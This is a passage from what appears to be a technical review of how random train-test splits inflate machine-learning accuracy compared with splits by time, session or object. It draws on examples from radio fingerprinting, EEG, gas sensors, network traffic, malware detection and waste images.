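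For comparison, AlHazbi and colleagues recorded each transmitter for three days without a break, which took 18 days in total. They divided each recording into ten chunks, trained the network on up to nine of them and tested it on another. The network misclassified about 1% of the test samples. They concluded that switching the radios off and on was a major cause of the loss of accuracy, and they suspect that restarting the software changes some of the radio's internal settings.

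The first of these experiments is strong evidence that the channel isn't the only cause, since accuracy was low even over a cable. The second is harder to interpret. Each transmitter had a single three-day recording, and chunks of that recording were in both the training and the test set. As with the drone signals, a network could score close to 1 by recognising the recording, even if it had learned nothing about the transmitter. The two experiments therefore differ both in whether the radios restarted and in whether the test data came from a recording used in training. The researchers could separate these by leaving all six transmitters switched on and recording each of them several times in turn. They would also have to restart the transmitter and the receiver separately to find out which of them changes, and they name this as future work.

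AlHazbi and colleagues changed the form of the input, whereas other groups have tried to make networks more robust by training them on many different channels. They took 100,000 I/Q samples at a time, separated the two clouds and divided the plane around each cloud into a grid of 224 × 224 tiles. They then counted the samples in each tile and turned the counts into colours, producing a picture of the cloud that an ordinary image network could classify. Counting so many samples averages out random noise and preserves the shape of the cloud. It also discards the order of the samples.

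This raised the accuracy over the cable from about 0.35 to over 0.9 when the network had five training runs. The researchers also tested the method over the air, with the transmitter in the living room of a villa, the receiver in the kitchen and two people walking around. They recorded three runs a day for four days and restarted the radios between recordings. Accuracy rose from about 0.45 with raw samples to about 0.85 with pictures, but still varied considerably from run to run.

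This split groups the data by run, but it doesn't test on an unseen day. The best scores came from training on 10 or 11 of the 12 runs, so the training data always included at least one other run from the test day. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement would remain on a fifth day.

### Twelve minutes of warm-up

Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui examined how transmitters behave right after they are switched on. They recorded 15 inexpensive Wi-Fi devices twice a day on three consecutive days, first during the two minutes after power-on and again about ten minutes later. All the devices sent identical packets, either through the same antenna one metre from the receiver or through a cable.

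In each packet, the strength of the I component rose and fell several times. The number of these humps increased while a device warmed up and became constant after about 12 minutes. To find out why, the researchers simulated packets with different hardware faults. A carrier frequency offset produced humps, and a larger offset produced more of them, but I/Q imbalance and phase noise produced none. The researchers then replaced one device's crystal with a highly stable external oscillator. The humps disappeared when the oscillator was set to exactly 40 MHz and returned when its frequency was set slightly lower. This is convincing evidence that the offset causes the humps and that its drift explains their change during warm-up.

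The effect on a network was large. Guessing would give about 7% here.

| Training data | Test data | Over the air | Over a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Just switched on | about 30% | about 20% |
| Warm | Warm, same day | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Warm | Warm, another day | 88% | 96% |
| Just switched on | Just switched on, another day | 62–70% | not tested |

A network trained on signals from warm devices usually misidentified the same devices in signals recorded 12 minutes earlier. The room and the day were the same, so the hardware itself had drifted. In the last row, a network trained on cold devices could still recognise most of them when they were cold again on another day, which indicates that the devices warmed up in a similar way each day.

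The results for warm devices also limit the conclusion of AlHazbi and colleagues, because they suggest that restarting a radio does not necessarily change its fingerprint. Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui restarted their devices every day, yet accuracy over the cable fell by only about four points. The five-minute recordings AlHazbi and colleagues made may have fallen entirely within the warm-up period, but the team says it calibrated its radios before each recording to exclude oscillator drift. It also used a different, more complex kind of radio and restarted the receiver. The two studies are compatible if restarting affects software-defined radios in particular, but nobody has tested this directly.

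Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui suggest that warm-up, rather than the channel, may explain the large losses in earlier studies. This is unlikely for the open-room experiments of Al-Shawabka and colleagues, because those radios received their timing from shared clocks. A warming crystal in one radio could hardly have shifted its carrier relative to the others. The shared clocks also made the task harder than it would be with independent devices, because the frequency offset could not help identify the transmitter.

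The channel still mattered in the warm-up study. The loss on another day was 12 points over the air instead of four, even though the devices were only a metre from the receiver and nothing in the room moved. The loss would probably have been greater if the devices had been farther away or if each had been in a different position.

### Why was the gap so small in a 5G test?

*Deep Learning-Based Physical Layer Authentication Using 5G NR Sounding Reference Signals* (Mallikarjun, Reski and colleagues, 2026) compared a random split with a chronological one and found a much smaller difference. A sounding reference signal is a known signal that a 5G device sends so the base station can measure the channel. The researchers trained a network to decide from these measurements whether a signal came from a legitimate device or an attacker. They used a software-defined radio as the legitimate device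 and an ordinary mobile phone as the attacker.

| Split | Accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.74% | 2.58% |
| Chronological | 97.48% | 3.92% |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks the network accepts equals the share of legitimate signals it rejects.

Under the chronological split, the network was trained and tested on the same days. Mallikarjun and colleagues recorded the legitimate device in four sessions on several days, but they used the first 70% of each session for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. The attacker's entire recording contained 511 signals, or about 41 seconds at the usual rate of 12.5 per second. If the phone transmitted without a break, the test signals began about six seconds after the last training signal.

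The task was also much easier than telling 20 similar radios apart, because there were only two devices and they had completely different hardware. The method is also meant to use the channel, assuming that an attacker in another place can't reproduce it. A network that recognises the legitimate device's channel is doing what the designers want, as long as the device stays where it is. Moving the device would test this assumption, but it was always about a metre from the base station.

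The accuracy figures are of little use in any case, because the test set contained 2,973 legitimate signals and only 77 attacks. A program that accepted everything would also score 97.48%. The paper also states that, at a threshold of 0.5, the network accepted all legitimate signals and rejected 84.3% of attacks, which would mean an accuracy of 99.6%. The equal error rate is more informative, but 3.9% of 77 attacks is three signals and 2.6% is two, so the reported difference between the splits is about one attack signal. Mallikarjun and colleagues are right to recommend splits by time or session, but their data can't show how large the inflation gap is.

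### From half an hour to fourteen months

Ships are a harder test because they move, so their channels keep changing. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and anybody with a suitable transmitter can claim another ship's identity. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded these signals at the Bosphorus in three sessions over 13 days. They trained a network on ships from the first session and used it to measure how closely each later signal resembled the known ones.

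To measure drift, they compared each new genuine signal with a set of signals from the first session that were held out of training. Let p be the share of this set that resembles the known fingerprints less closely than the new signal does. If the new signals come from the same distribution as the set, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and −ln p averages 1. A higher average means that genuine signals have moved away from their fingerprints.

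| Separation of training and test data | Average of −ln p |
|---|---|
| Random split within the session | 1.00 |
| At least half an hour | 1.48 |
| About 5 days | 1.53 |
| At least 10 days | 1.61 |

About four-fifths of the total change was already present at the shortest separation, and the rest came over the following ten days. In this setting, whether the test signals came from outside the training period mattered more than how many days had passed, and a random split did not reveal the change at all.

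The fingerprints were still useful after ten days, but the alarm threshold needed resetting. By accumulating evidence over 50 signals, the detector distinguished unknown ships from known ones with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.899 for the best method that judged each signal alone. With the threshold from the first session, it would have raised false alarms for 20.9% of genuine streams. Resetting the threshold using the first quarter of the known ships' new traffic lowered that rate to 5.3%.

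Some recent studies report hardly any loss of accuracy on another day. In *AI-Assisted RF Fingerprinting for Identification of User Devices in 5G and FutureG* (2025), Jawne, Sklivanitis and colleagues used 5G signals recorded at an outdoor university testbed on two consecutive days. They converted the signals into spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and divided neighbouring parts of each spectrogram by one another to cancel the effect of the channel. Using fingerprints from a residual network, they identified the transmitter of every test packet, whichever day they trained on.

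This perfect score comes from only three transmitters and 34 packets from each. The dataset contains less than four seconds of signal per transmitter and day. The transmitters were also at different sites, hundreds of metres from the receiver. If they stayed there overnight, a network could have recognised a site on the second day by any part of the channel that the division did not remove. Jawne and colleagues could not verify whether each transmitter sent the same signal on both days. When they trained another type of network, an LSTM, on the first day, its accuracy fell from 98% on that day to 85% on the second. When they trained it on the second day, its accuracy rose from 88% on that day to 92% on the first, which suggests that such small tests are unstable.

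Other studies changed the receiver as well as the day. In *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025), a network trained on signals from the first day scored 68%, 70% and 65% on the next three days with receivers that weren't used in training. Accuracy didn't decline steadily over these days, and the design doesn't show how much of the error is due to the new receivers. Training with five receivers raised the average to 79%. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 81.25% across days and 81.53% on the same day, but only after the network was adapted to the new conditions with a few labelled samples. With fewer labelled samples, the loss was two to three points. The result is mainly relevant to operators who can label some new signals.

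Hardware traces can apparently last much longer than a few days. *CSI-RFF* (2026) extracts small deviations from a Wi-Fi receiver's channel estimates and reports that the fingerprints of two network cards remained stable over a gap of 14 months. Recognising a card among many similar ones requires a stable fingerprint, but a test of two cards doesn't show how often recognition would succeed. A neural network may fail on the next day even though a usable trace is still in the signal, because it learned something else.

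In many datasets, a radio's trace cannot be separated from the effects of the recording session. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, analysed recordings of 122 Wi-Fi radios of the same model. Identifying one of 122 radios takes 6.9 bits of information, and Han estimates that the signals contained at least 3.3 bits, enough to narrow the choice to about 12. But each radio was recorded in only one session, so these bits may describe the radio, the session or both. The estimate is also uncertain, because Han chose a calibrated version after the uncalibrated one had changed sign.

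A new collection of Bluetooth recordings should make it easier to separate the causes. *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting* (2026) describes recordings and temperature measurements of devices as they warm up, plus recordings from two different days and others made about a year apart. Researchers can train a network on warm devices at room temperature, then test it separately on cold devices, on the next day and after a year. The collection also includes indoor and outdoor recordings, so they can compare the effect of a new place with that of a later date.

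## In which other fields has a different split changed the result?

Outside radio fingerprinting, researchers have often recorded each class in a single stretch of time, or taken many samples from one session and shuffled them. Several groups have revisited such datasets, changed the split or the experiment, and reported how much of the original result remained.

### Forty kinds of picture in forty blocks

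Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An earlier study with 12 kinds had reached 29%.

Six volunteers each saw 2,000 pictures, 50 of each kind, for half a second per picture. The 50 pictures of each kind appeared in a row, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. Psychologists call this a block design and often prefer it because it produces a stronger signal. The researchers used 80% of the pictures for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept all recordings of one picture in the same set.

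This split grouped the recordings by picture instead of by block. Scalp voltages drift, partly because of slow changes in the skin. Each person saw each kind of picture in a single block, so a network could identify the block from the drift and give the right answer without any information about the picture. If the test pictures were chosen at random, about 96% of them had at least one direct neighbour in the training set, shown half a second earlier or later and with the same label.

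Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, ran the original network on the released data under different conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original split | 93.7% |
| Original split, one random millisecond of each recording | 92.9% |
| Original split, frequencies below 14 Hz removed | 32.4% |
| Trained on five people, tested on the sixth | 2.7% |

The brain's response to a picture changes over time, so a network that does as well with one random millisecond as with the whole recording is probably using something that stays constant. Removing the slow frequencies, which include the drift, lowered the network's score by 61 points. The original paper described a filter of this kind, but Spampinato's team told Li and colleagues by email that the description was a misprint and that they had not applied the filter.

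The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because holding out a person changes the brain and the fit of the electrodes as well as the block. A network could fail this test even if it had learned how the other five people respond to pictures. No better split is possible with these data, since holding out one block of one person would remove that person's only examples of the class.

Li and colleagues therefore made new recordings. One volunteer saw the same pictures in blocks and, separately, in random order. On unfiltered data, a linear classifier labelled every test recording correctly when the pictures came in blocks, but only 2.7% when they came in random order. When the researchers gave the randomly ordered recordings false labels, one for each stretch of 50 pictures regardless of what the pictures showed, accuracy became nearly perfect again.

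Li and colleagues also tested the original paper's second claim, that EEG could help train an image classifier. Spampinato and colleagues had trained an image network to reproduce the output of their EEG network. Li and colleagues replaced that output with random numbers that were similar within each class, and the image network could reproduce these just as well. The training's success therefore depended on the class labels, not on anything specific to the brain.

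### The reply from the original team

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded that slow drift had inflated the original accuracy. When they kept only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%. They take the second figure as evidence that the recordings contain information about the pictures. But they used the original split again, so the training and test recordings still came from the same blocks.

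They argue that activity above 55 Hz changes too quickly to link recordings made seconds apart. However, the strength of a fast signal can change slowly, for instance as a person gradually tenses a muscle, so the filter doesn't remove every trace of the block.

Palazzo and colleagues also applied the trained networks to the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a network relying on drift should assign a blank recording to the kind of picture shown just before or after it. The networks did this for 4% to 9% of the blank recordings, and chance would give 5%. This is good evidence against a trace lasting tens of seconds, but weaker evidence against a shorter one, because the middle of a blank screen is five seconds from the nearest picture, while a test picture usually had a training picture right next to it. They themselves say that correlations in EEG seem to last a few seconds.

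The two teams disagree most sharply about the false labels. The published version of the critique, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reports 53.4% accuracy for real classes shown in blocks and 53.3% for false labels, both on filtered data. If networks do no better with real classes than with false labels, they have presumably learned only the block. When Palazzo and colleagues repeated the experiment with six volunteers, their networks scored only 5% to 11% with false labels.

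They blame the difference on the critics' sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes without a reported break, compared with about four minutes in the original study. They argue that tired volunteers would stop attending to the pictures, and the drift would dominate. They also object that Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each person. They argue that because drift differs between people, a network trained on everybody's recordings has to find something more general. But the original team had also trained on everybody's recordings, and the network still scored 93.7% on the unfiltered data.

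False labels also worked fairly well in the reply's own data under some conditions. With the critics' type of network, one network per person and their filter, accuracy was 33.5% for real classes in blocks and 19.6% for false labels. With the team's newer network and everyone's recordings combined, the figures were 40.5% and 15.8%. The remaining difference may be a real response to the pictures, but it may also have come from the sessions, because the false-label recordings were from a new experiment with longer sessions and fewer pictures.

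Both teams found that no network did better than chance with true labels when the pictures came in random order. Palazzo and colleagues think that rapidly mixing the pictures suppresses the brain's response, while Li and colleagues think there is no usable information. Researchers could decide between these explanations by showing each person each kind of picture in two well-separated blocks, then training a network on one block and testing it on the other. This would keep the advantages of a block design.

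### Watermelons and clean air

*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) tested classifiers on EEG recorded from watermelons. A classifier could recover the labels when continuous recordings with the same label were split between the training and test sets. A watermelon does not respond to pictures or voices, so the classifier must have used slow drift in the signal. According to the paper, the same effect can produce high accuracy in other tasks, such as recognising emotions or the direction of the voice a listener is following. The watermelon recordings don't show how much of any particular human result came from drift, because people may also respond to what they see or hear.

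Researchers could run a similar control on a dataset of gas measurements without making new recordings. Metal-oxide gas sensors each react to many gases, so engineers combine several sensors and train a classifier on the pattern of their readings. This popular dataset contains such readings, collected in a wind tunnel over 16 months. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) counts at least 17 publications that used it to compare classifiers.

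The experimenters had measured different gases in different periods, and the sensors had drifted in the meantime. The researchers who re-examined the data found that the baseline alone, the reading before any gas had entered the tunnel, was enough to identify which gas would follow. When they chose the recordings with the least drift and corrected them as far as they could, classifiers did far worse than on the full dataset. They concluded that the earlier results are probably much too optimistic. Releasing the gases in random order would have kept the drift from predicting the gas.

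The baseline test is more direct than the blank-screen test in the EEG dispute. Each baseline comes shortly before the measurement in the same trial, so the test would detect even a trace that changes fairly quickly. But like the test that recognised the photoacoustic instruments, it shows only that a shortcut is available, so the second experiment, with less drift, was also necessary.

### Identical connections on both sides of the split

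Network operators want to know which application is using an internet connection, for example to give video calls priority. Encryption hides the content, but a classifier can still use the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) compared the best published methods for 15 such tasks with a program that finds the most similar training connection and copies its label. The same strategy scored close to 100% on the shuffled pump clips. On average, the program scored only 2.88 points below the published methods, and it beat them on two datasets.

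Jerabek and colleagues looked for the reason and found duplicates. In more than half of the 12 datasets, over 50% of the connections had exactly the same packet sequence as another connection, so a random split puts copies into both the training and test sets. The program did better on datasets with more duplicates within a class (rank correlation 0.74). A correlation across so few datasets can't establish the cause, since traffic with many duplicates may be easier to classify.

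One dataset contains examples of DNS-over-HTTPS, a protocol that browsers use to look up web addresses over an encrypted connection. Under a random split of this dataset, a program scored 98.66%. It scored 79.61% when Jerabek and colleagues trained it on connections to some servers and tested it on connections to others.

They also calculated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on each test set, which can be below 100% because identical connections sometimes have different labels. If seven of ten identical connections come from one application and three from another, even the best possible classifier gets only seven right. For DNS-over-HTTPS, the limit was 98.79% under the random split and 98.59% under the split by server. Better methods could gain only 0.13 points under the random split, which made the problem look solved, but 19 points under the split by server.

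Duplicates in a test set are sometimes realistic, because many phones send the same request to the same server and will keep doing so. Jerabek and colleagues accept duplicates that would also occur in use. A test on later data includes these repetitions and leaves out those that shuffling creates. Jerabek and colleagues ran such a test on traffic that used QUIC, a newer internet protocol.

| Test data | Accuracy |
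|---|---|
| Random split | 79.41% |
| First week after training | 75.53% |
| Second week | 71.88% |
| Third week | 70.99% |

Google changed the security certificates of most of its services in the first of these weeks, which altered the packet sizes and made some stored connections useless. This was real drift that no split of the earlier data could have revealed. Even so, a program that only copies labels kept almost 90% of its accuracy after three weeks.

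### Five services, eleven months

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, found a larger loss with more elaborate methods. They tested three networks, ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba, which are trained on unlabelled traffic before labelled traffic. The data were collected over about eleven months. They kept 89 applications with enough examples on enough different days and grouped them into five kinds of service. They trained on 70% of the connections under the random split, and under the time-based split they trained on everything before 6 May 2021 and tested on the rest.

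The table gives macro-F1 scores. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues froze the pretrained part of the network and used the labels to train only a small classifier on top.

| Network | Random split | Later data | Random split, frozen | Later data, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 93.88% | 74.56% | 55.12% | 50.03% |
| YaTC | 89.49% | 74.90% | 27.66% | 27.71% |
| NetMamba | 90.36% | 74.54% | 23.86% | 20.75% |

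The fully trained networks lost between 15 and 19 points on later data. ET-BERT led the other two by at least three points under the random split, but all three scored within half a point of each other on later data.

The frozen networks scored nearly as badly on the random split as on later data, so freezing caused most of the loss in accuracy. Liu and colleagues treat the low scores on later data as further evidence that these methods depend on a test from the same period, but the random-split scores don't support this. The comparison suggests that the networks learn most of what fails later while they train on the labels, although a network that scores 24% can't drop much further.

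The networks read the raw bytes of the packets, and some of these bytes have little to do with the service. A session identifier is a random number for one connection, and the "time to live" field depends on the packet's route to the recording point. Liu and colleagues propose SEROA, a method that learns to fill in missing bytes only in fields that stay stable over time. It also learns to give the same output when the unstable fields change, and to remove information about the recording date.

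SEROA scored 94.37% under the random split and 82.19% on later data, a drop of 12 points. Most of its advantage over ET-BERT, which has the same architecture, seems to come from choosing the right fields, since it still scored 81.23% on later data without its other two components. On the harder task of telling the 89 applications apart, this reduced version scored 74.67% and the full version 72.14%. The other two components helped mainly when the network was frozen.

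The time-based split separated connections recorded close together, but it also introduced new traffic. Liu and colleagues showed that, for all five services, packet features differed more between training and test data under the time-based split than under the random one. So the traffic had changed, but we can't tell from their experiment how many of the 15 to 19 points are due to this and how many to the networks' reliance on details of the training period.

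In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, Maali, Alrawi and McCann compared a change of date with a change of place. They reproduced ten methods that recognise household devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, by their network traffic. They recorded traffic from 90 devices in Britain and the United States, including 13 that both laboratories had. Performance fell by 19.32% after one week and by up to 85.90% after a year. Testing on identical devices in the other laboratory lowered it by between 7.5% and 74%, so a new network can reduce performance almost as much as a year's delay.

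An earlier evaluation had reported a method that worked on six datasets, but Maali and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They found that its published code always tested on the training data, whatever settings the user chose. The earlier team answered their questions with a sample configuration, but Maali and colleagues still could not reconcile the paper's claims with its code.

### Rules for tests over time

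A random split of data from several months also trains a classifier on samples that are newer than some of those it is tested on. When the test includes a sample from March, the training set contains samples from April. This is a serious problem in malware detection, where attackers keep changing their programs. A detector trained on April's version of a malicious app will more easily recognise the March version, but that detector could not have existed in March.

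Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues proposed three rules for such tests in *TESSERACT* (2019), a study of Android malware. All training apps must be older than all test apps. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must both date from that period. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, because when malware is rare, a detector raises more false alarms for each malicious app it catches.

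The rule about matching periods addresses the problem found in the gas dataset. If a researcher collects harmless apps from 2014 and malicious ones from 2016, a classifier could separate them by their use of any function that Android introduced in 2015. The EEG and gas datasets break this rule completely, since each period contains only one class.

*TESSERACT* also introduced a measure, the area under time, that summarises how a detector holds up over N successive test periods. If f(k) is its score in period k, then

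AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1.

This measure is the average height of the line that joins the scores, and it equals 1 for a detector that is always perfect. For the three weeks of QUIC traffic, it is 0.726. A detector that drops steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same value as one that stays at 0.7, so the curve is still worth reporting.

### Photographs of the same rubbish

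Samples can come in groups even when time plays no part in a dataset. For example, researchers who train waste classifiers usually photograph each item several times. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, reviewed 30 studies of waste images. None kept all the photographs of an item on the same side of the split. Twenty divided the images without any grouping, nine did not describe the split, and one added a test set from a different day.

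Jahan and colleagues then took 4,160 photographs of 172 objects in 23 classes, such as mango peel, plastic bottles and syringes, and recorded which object each one showed. A random split put photographs of 155 of the objects in both the training set and the test set. They also tested a split that held out whole objects, a fifth of the data at a time. The table gives macro-F1 scores for networks pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs and for networks trained only on the waste images.

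| Network | Random split | Unseen objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 100% | 98.82% | 1.2 |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100% | 97.91% | 2.1 |
| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.21% | 79.54% | 18.7 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.87% | 81.42% | 15.4 |

The two versions of MobileNetV3-L differ only in pretraining and training schedule. Their scores were 1.8 points apart on a random split and 18.4 points apart on unseen objects. With only five to ten objects per class, the network trained from scratch had little chance to learn what all syringes have in common. On unseen objects, the two networks trained from scratch classified 11% to 13% of the medical waste photographs as other kinds of waste, compared with less than 1% for the pretrained networks.

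Holding out objects tested the networks on new rubbish but not in new surroundings, so a small gap did not mean that the pretrained networks would work elsewhere. The photographs came from two districts in northern Bangladesh, and nearly all showed objects indoors. On photographs that another team had taken in the streets of Dhaka, the pretrained networks' accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower than on the unseen objects. None of the networks recognised any mango peels.

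### Why the gaps differ in size

The table compares some of the results. The scores for waste and for the five services are macro-F1, and the others are accuracies.

| Data and method | Original or random split | Changed split | Gap | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, original network | 93.7% | 2.7% | 91.0 | Person |
| Five services, ET-BERT | 93.9% | 74.6% | 19.3 | Later months |
| DNS-over-HTTPS, label copying | 98.7% | 79.6% | 19.1 | Servers |
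| Waste, MobileNetV3-L from scratch | 98.2% | 79.5% | 18.7 | Objects |
| QUIC, label copying | 79.4% | 71.0% | 8.4 | Third later week |
| Waste, pretrained ConvNeXt-T | 100% | 98.8% | 1.2 | Objects |

The number of separate recordings per class explains part of the differences. In the EEG data, each person had only one block for each kind of picture, so that person's recordings gave no way to distinguish the effect of the picture from the effect of the block. The waste data had at least five objects per class. A network could still memorise those objects, but only features that several of them shared would help it classify a new one. The traffic datasets contain connections from many users and days.

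The size of the gap also depends on how difficult the task is, as it did in Shulman's model of the drone recordings. Pretrained networks recognise syringes and bottles easily, so their gap could hardly have been larger than a point or two. Recognising 40 kinds of object from scalp voltages may be close to impossible, in which case a different split could remove almost all of the original score.

The number of classes also limits the gap, because a classifier that has learned nothing still guesses right some of the time. Three of the gaps in the table are about 19 points, but they aren't equally serious. If the two classes in the DNS-over-HTTPS data were equally common, guessing would score 50%, and the program would have lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. ET-BERT, which had to choose among five services, lost about a quarter of its advantage.

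What the classifier memorised may also remain useful. Unlike a particular piece of mango peel, a connection from last week often recurs exactly, so a program that copies labels lost only four points in the first week on QUIC traffic. The ET-BERT test covered a longer period than the QUIC test, and ET-BERT reads header bytes specific to one connection or route, which probably explains much of its larger loss.

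## Does a fall in accuracy on later data prove that a shortcut was learned?

A fall in accuracy shows that the later data differ from the training data in a way that affects the network's performance. A shortcut that no longer works is one possible reason. The relation between inputs and labels may also have changed, splitting the data by time may have left fewer samples for training, or the later data may be harder for any network.

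A changed mix of classes can lower accuracy even if the network classifies every pump as before. Suppose it gets 95% of clips from intact pumps right and 65% of clips from worn ones. If nine clips in ten come from intact pumps, its accuracy is 92%. If only half do, its accuracy is 80%. The engineer can detect this by reporting accuracy for each class.

### From 93% to 70%

Suppose she has recorded many pumps in a dozen sessions in spring and another dozen in autumn. She trains three networks on equal numbers of clips and gets the following hypothetical results.

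| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips from both seasons | Other clips from both seasons | 93% |
| Some autumn sessions | Other autumn sessions | 90% |
| Spring sessions | Autumn sessions | 70% |

The inflation gap is 23 points. The autumn clips can't be very hard in themselves, since a network trained in autumn gets 90% of them right. A shortage of training clips can't explain the gap either, because all three networks had the same number. So 20 of the 23 points come from some difference between the seasons. The other three probably arise because the random split put clips from the same sessions in both the training and test sets, although its test set also contained spring clips, which may be slightly easier.

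A shortcut would explain the 20-point drop if sensor B was usually on the worn pumps in spring but not in autumn, but drift would explain it just as well. The factory may have switched to a lubricant that lowered the pitch of the rattle, or it may have tightened its wear limit. The spring sessions may also have covered fewer pumps, even with the same number of clips. In radio fingerprinting, switching the devices off and on between recordings may have been enough to lower accuracy.

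The 90% could also depend on a shortcut. If sensor B was on the worn pumps in every autumn session, a network could use the hum to classify clips from new autumn sessions. Training within the later period therefore shows that something in the recordings, which may or may not be the rattle, predicts the autumn labels.

### Matching the size of the training set

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) uses a size-matched control on real data. The study covers 2,047 benchmark datasets, all tables rather than images or signals, and includes a separate experiment on datasets with a column that appears to give a time. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, every model trains on 80% of the rows. In walk-forward evaluation, each model trains on the earlier rows and is tested on the next ones, so the first models have much less training data. Roth therefore repeated the walk-forward evaluation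 with the rows shuffled and the training sets the same size as before. The difference between the shuffled and ordered scores excludes the effect of training-set size.

| Datasets | Number | Average difference in AUROC | Share with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only sound like a time | 23 | +0.002 | not given |

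Shuffling raised the score on only about eight of the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. The largest difference was 0.12, on a sample of 20,000 rows from the credit card fraud dataset, but on all 284,000 rows the difference was 0.013. If the average of 0.023 includes the larger figure, that dataset accounts for more than a third of the average.

These differences are much smaller than most of the gaps found with radio signals or EEG. Roth tested classical algorithms on tabular data and warns that the results may not apply to other kinds of data. The control also can't separate the effects of drift and leakage, because shuffling both lets a model train on later data and puts rows from the same day on both sides of the split.

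### How much can drift do by itself?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) measured how time affects different kinds of network. One of their datasets contains 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013, and the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. The two sexes are about equally common throughout the period, so the year alone hardly helps to predict the label. This rules out the kind of shortcut found in the EEG and gas data.

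Each network was trained on all portraits up to a cut-off year, then tested on held-out portraits from that year and on portraits from every later period. Accuracy was averaged over the possible cut-off years. The larger convolutional networks scored about 93% on portraits from the cut-off year and 79% on later ones. A small network with no built-in knowledge of image structure fell from about 69% to 62%. Frozen pretrained networks lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

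So accuracy can fall by 14 points even when nothing is wrong with how the classes were distributed over time. Drift on this scale would explain most of the 20-point fall in the pump example. But the portraits span a century, so we can't use them to estimate how much drift to expect between spring and autumn.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit a period best degrade fastest. This is true of the portraits in percentage points, but guessing would already score 50%. The small network lost about 36% of its advantage over guessing and the convolutional networks lost about a third, so the small network was hardly more robust. The pattern also didn't appear in every task. When the networks assigned subject categories to scientific abstracts, most lost only about three points of AUROC, whatever their design.

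The portraits also show that drift and shortcuts can be hard to tell apart, even in principle. Hairstyle may predict the recorded sex well in 1950 and poorly in 1980. It would then be a useful feature for classifying portraits from the 1950s but a spurious one for a classifier meant to cover the whole century. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive and do not isolate the cues their networks used.

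### Dividing the fall by formula

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in performance into three parts. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the later data. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the network's average loss under the old relation between input and label, and R_Q(x) its average loss under the new one. A direct comparison of the two is possible only for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives an input a weight proportional to

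p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the two periods. The increase in loss is then the sum of

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the loss from inputs that were already hard and have become more common,
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], the loss from a changed relation between input and label, and
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training,

where E with a subscript means the average over that distribution.

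As an invented example, suppose the only relevant property of a clip is whether it comes from a quiet hall or a noisy one. In spring, 80% of clips come from the quiet hall, but in autumn only 20% do. The network's error rates are as follows.

| | Quiet hall | Noisy hall | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Autumn | 10% | 35% | 30% |

The shared distribution weights both halls equally, so its average error is 10% with the spring rates and 22.5% with the autumn rates. Of the total rise of 23 percentage points, 3 come from the greater share of noisy clips, 12.5 from the change in error within each hall, and 7.5 from the autumn clips being concentrated in the noisy hall, where the network now does worst.

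Real inputs don't fall into two groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which period an input comes from. Early samples get more weight the more they resemble later ones, and later samples get more weight the more they resemble early ones. The classifier is also a useful control, because if it can't predict the period better than chance, harder or unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy. The engineer should train it separately on worn and intact pumps. Otherwise, it could succeed just because worn pumps have become more common. If it predicts the period perfectly, the periods have no inputs in common, and the decomposition can't be calculated.

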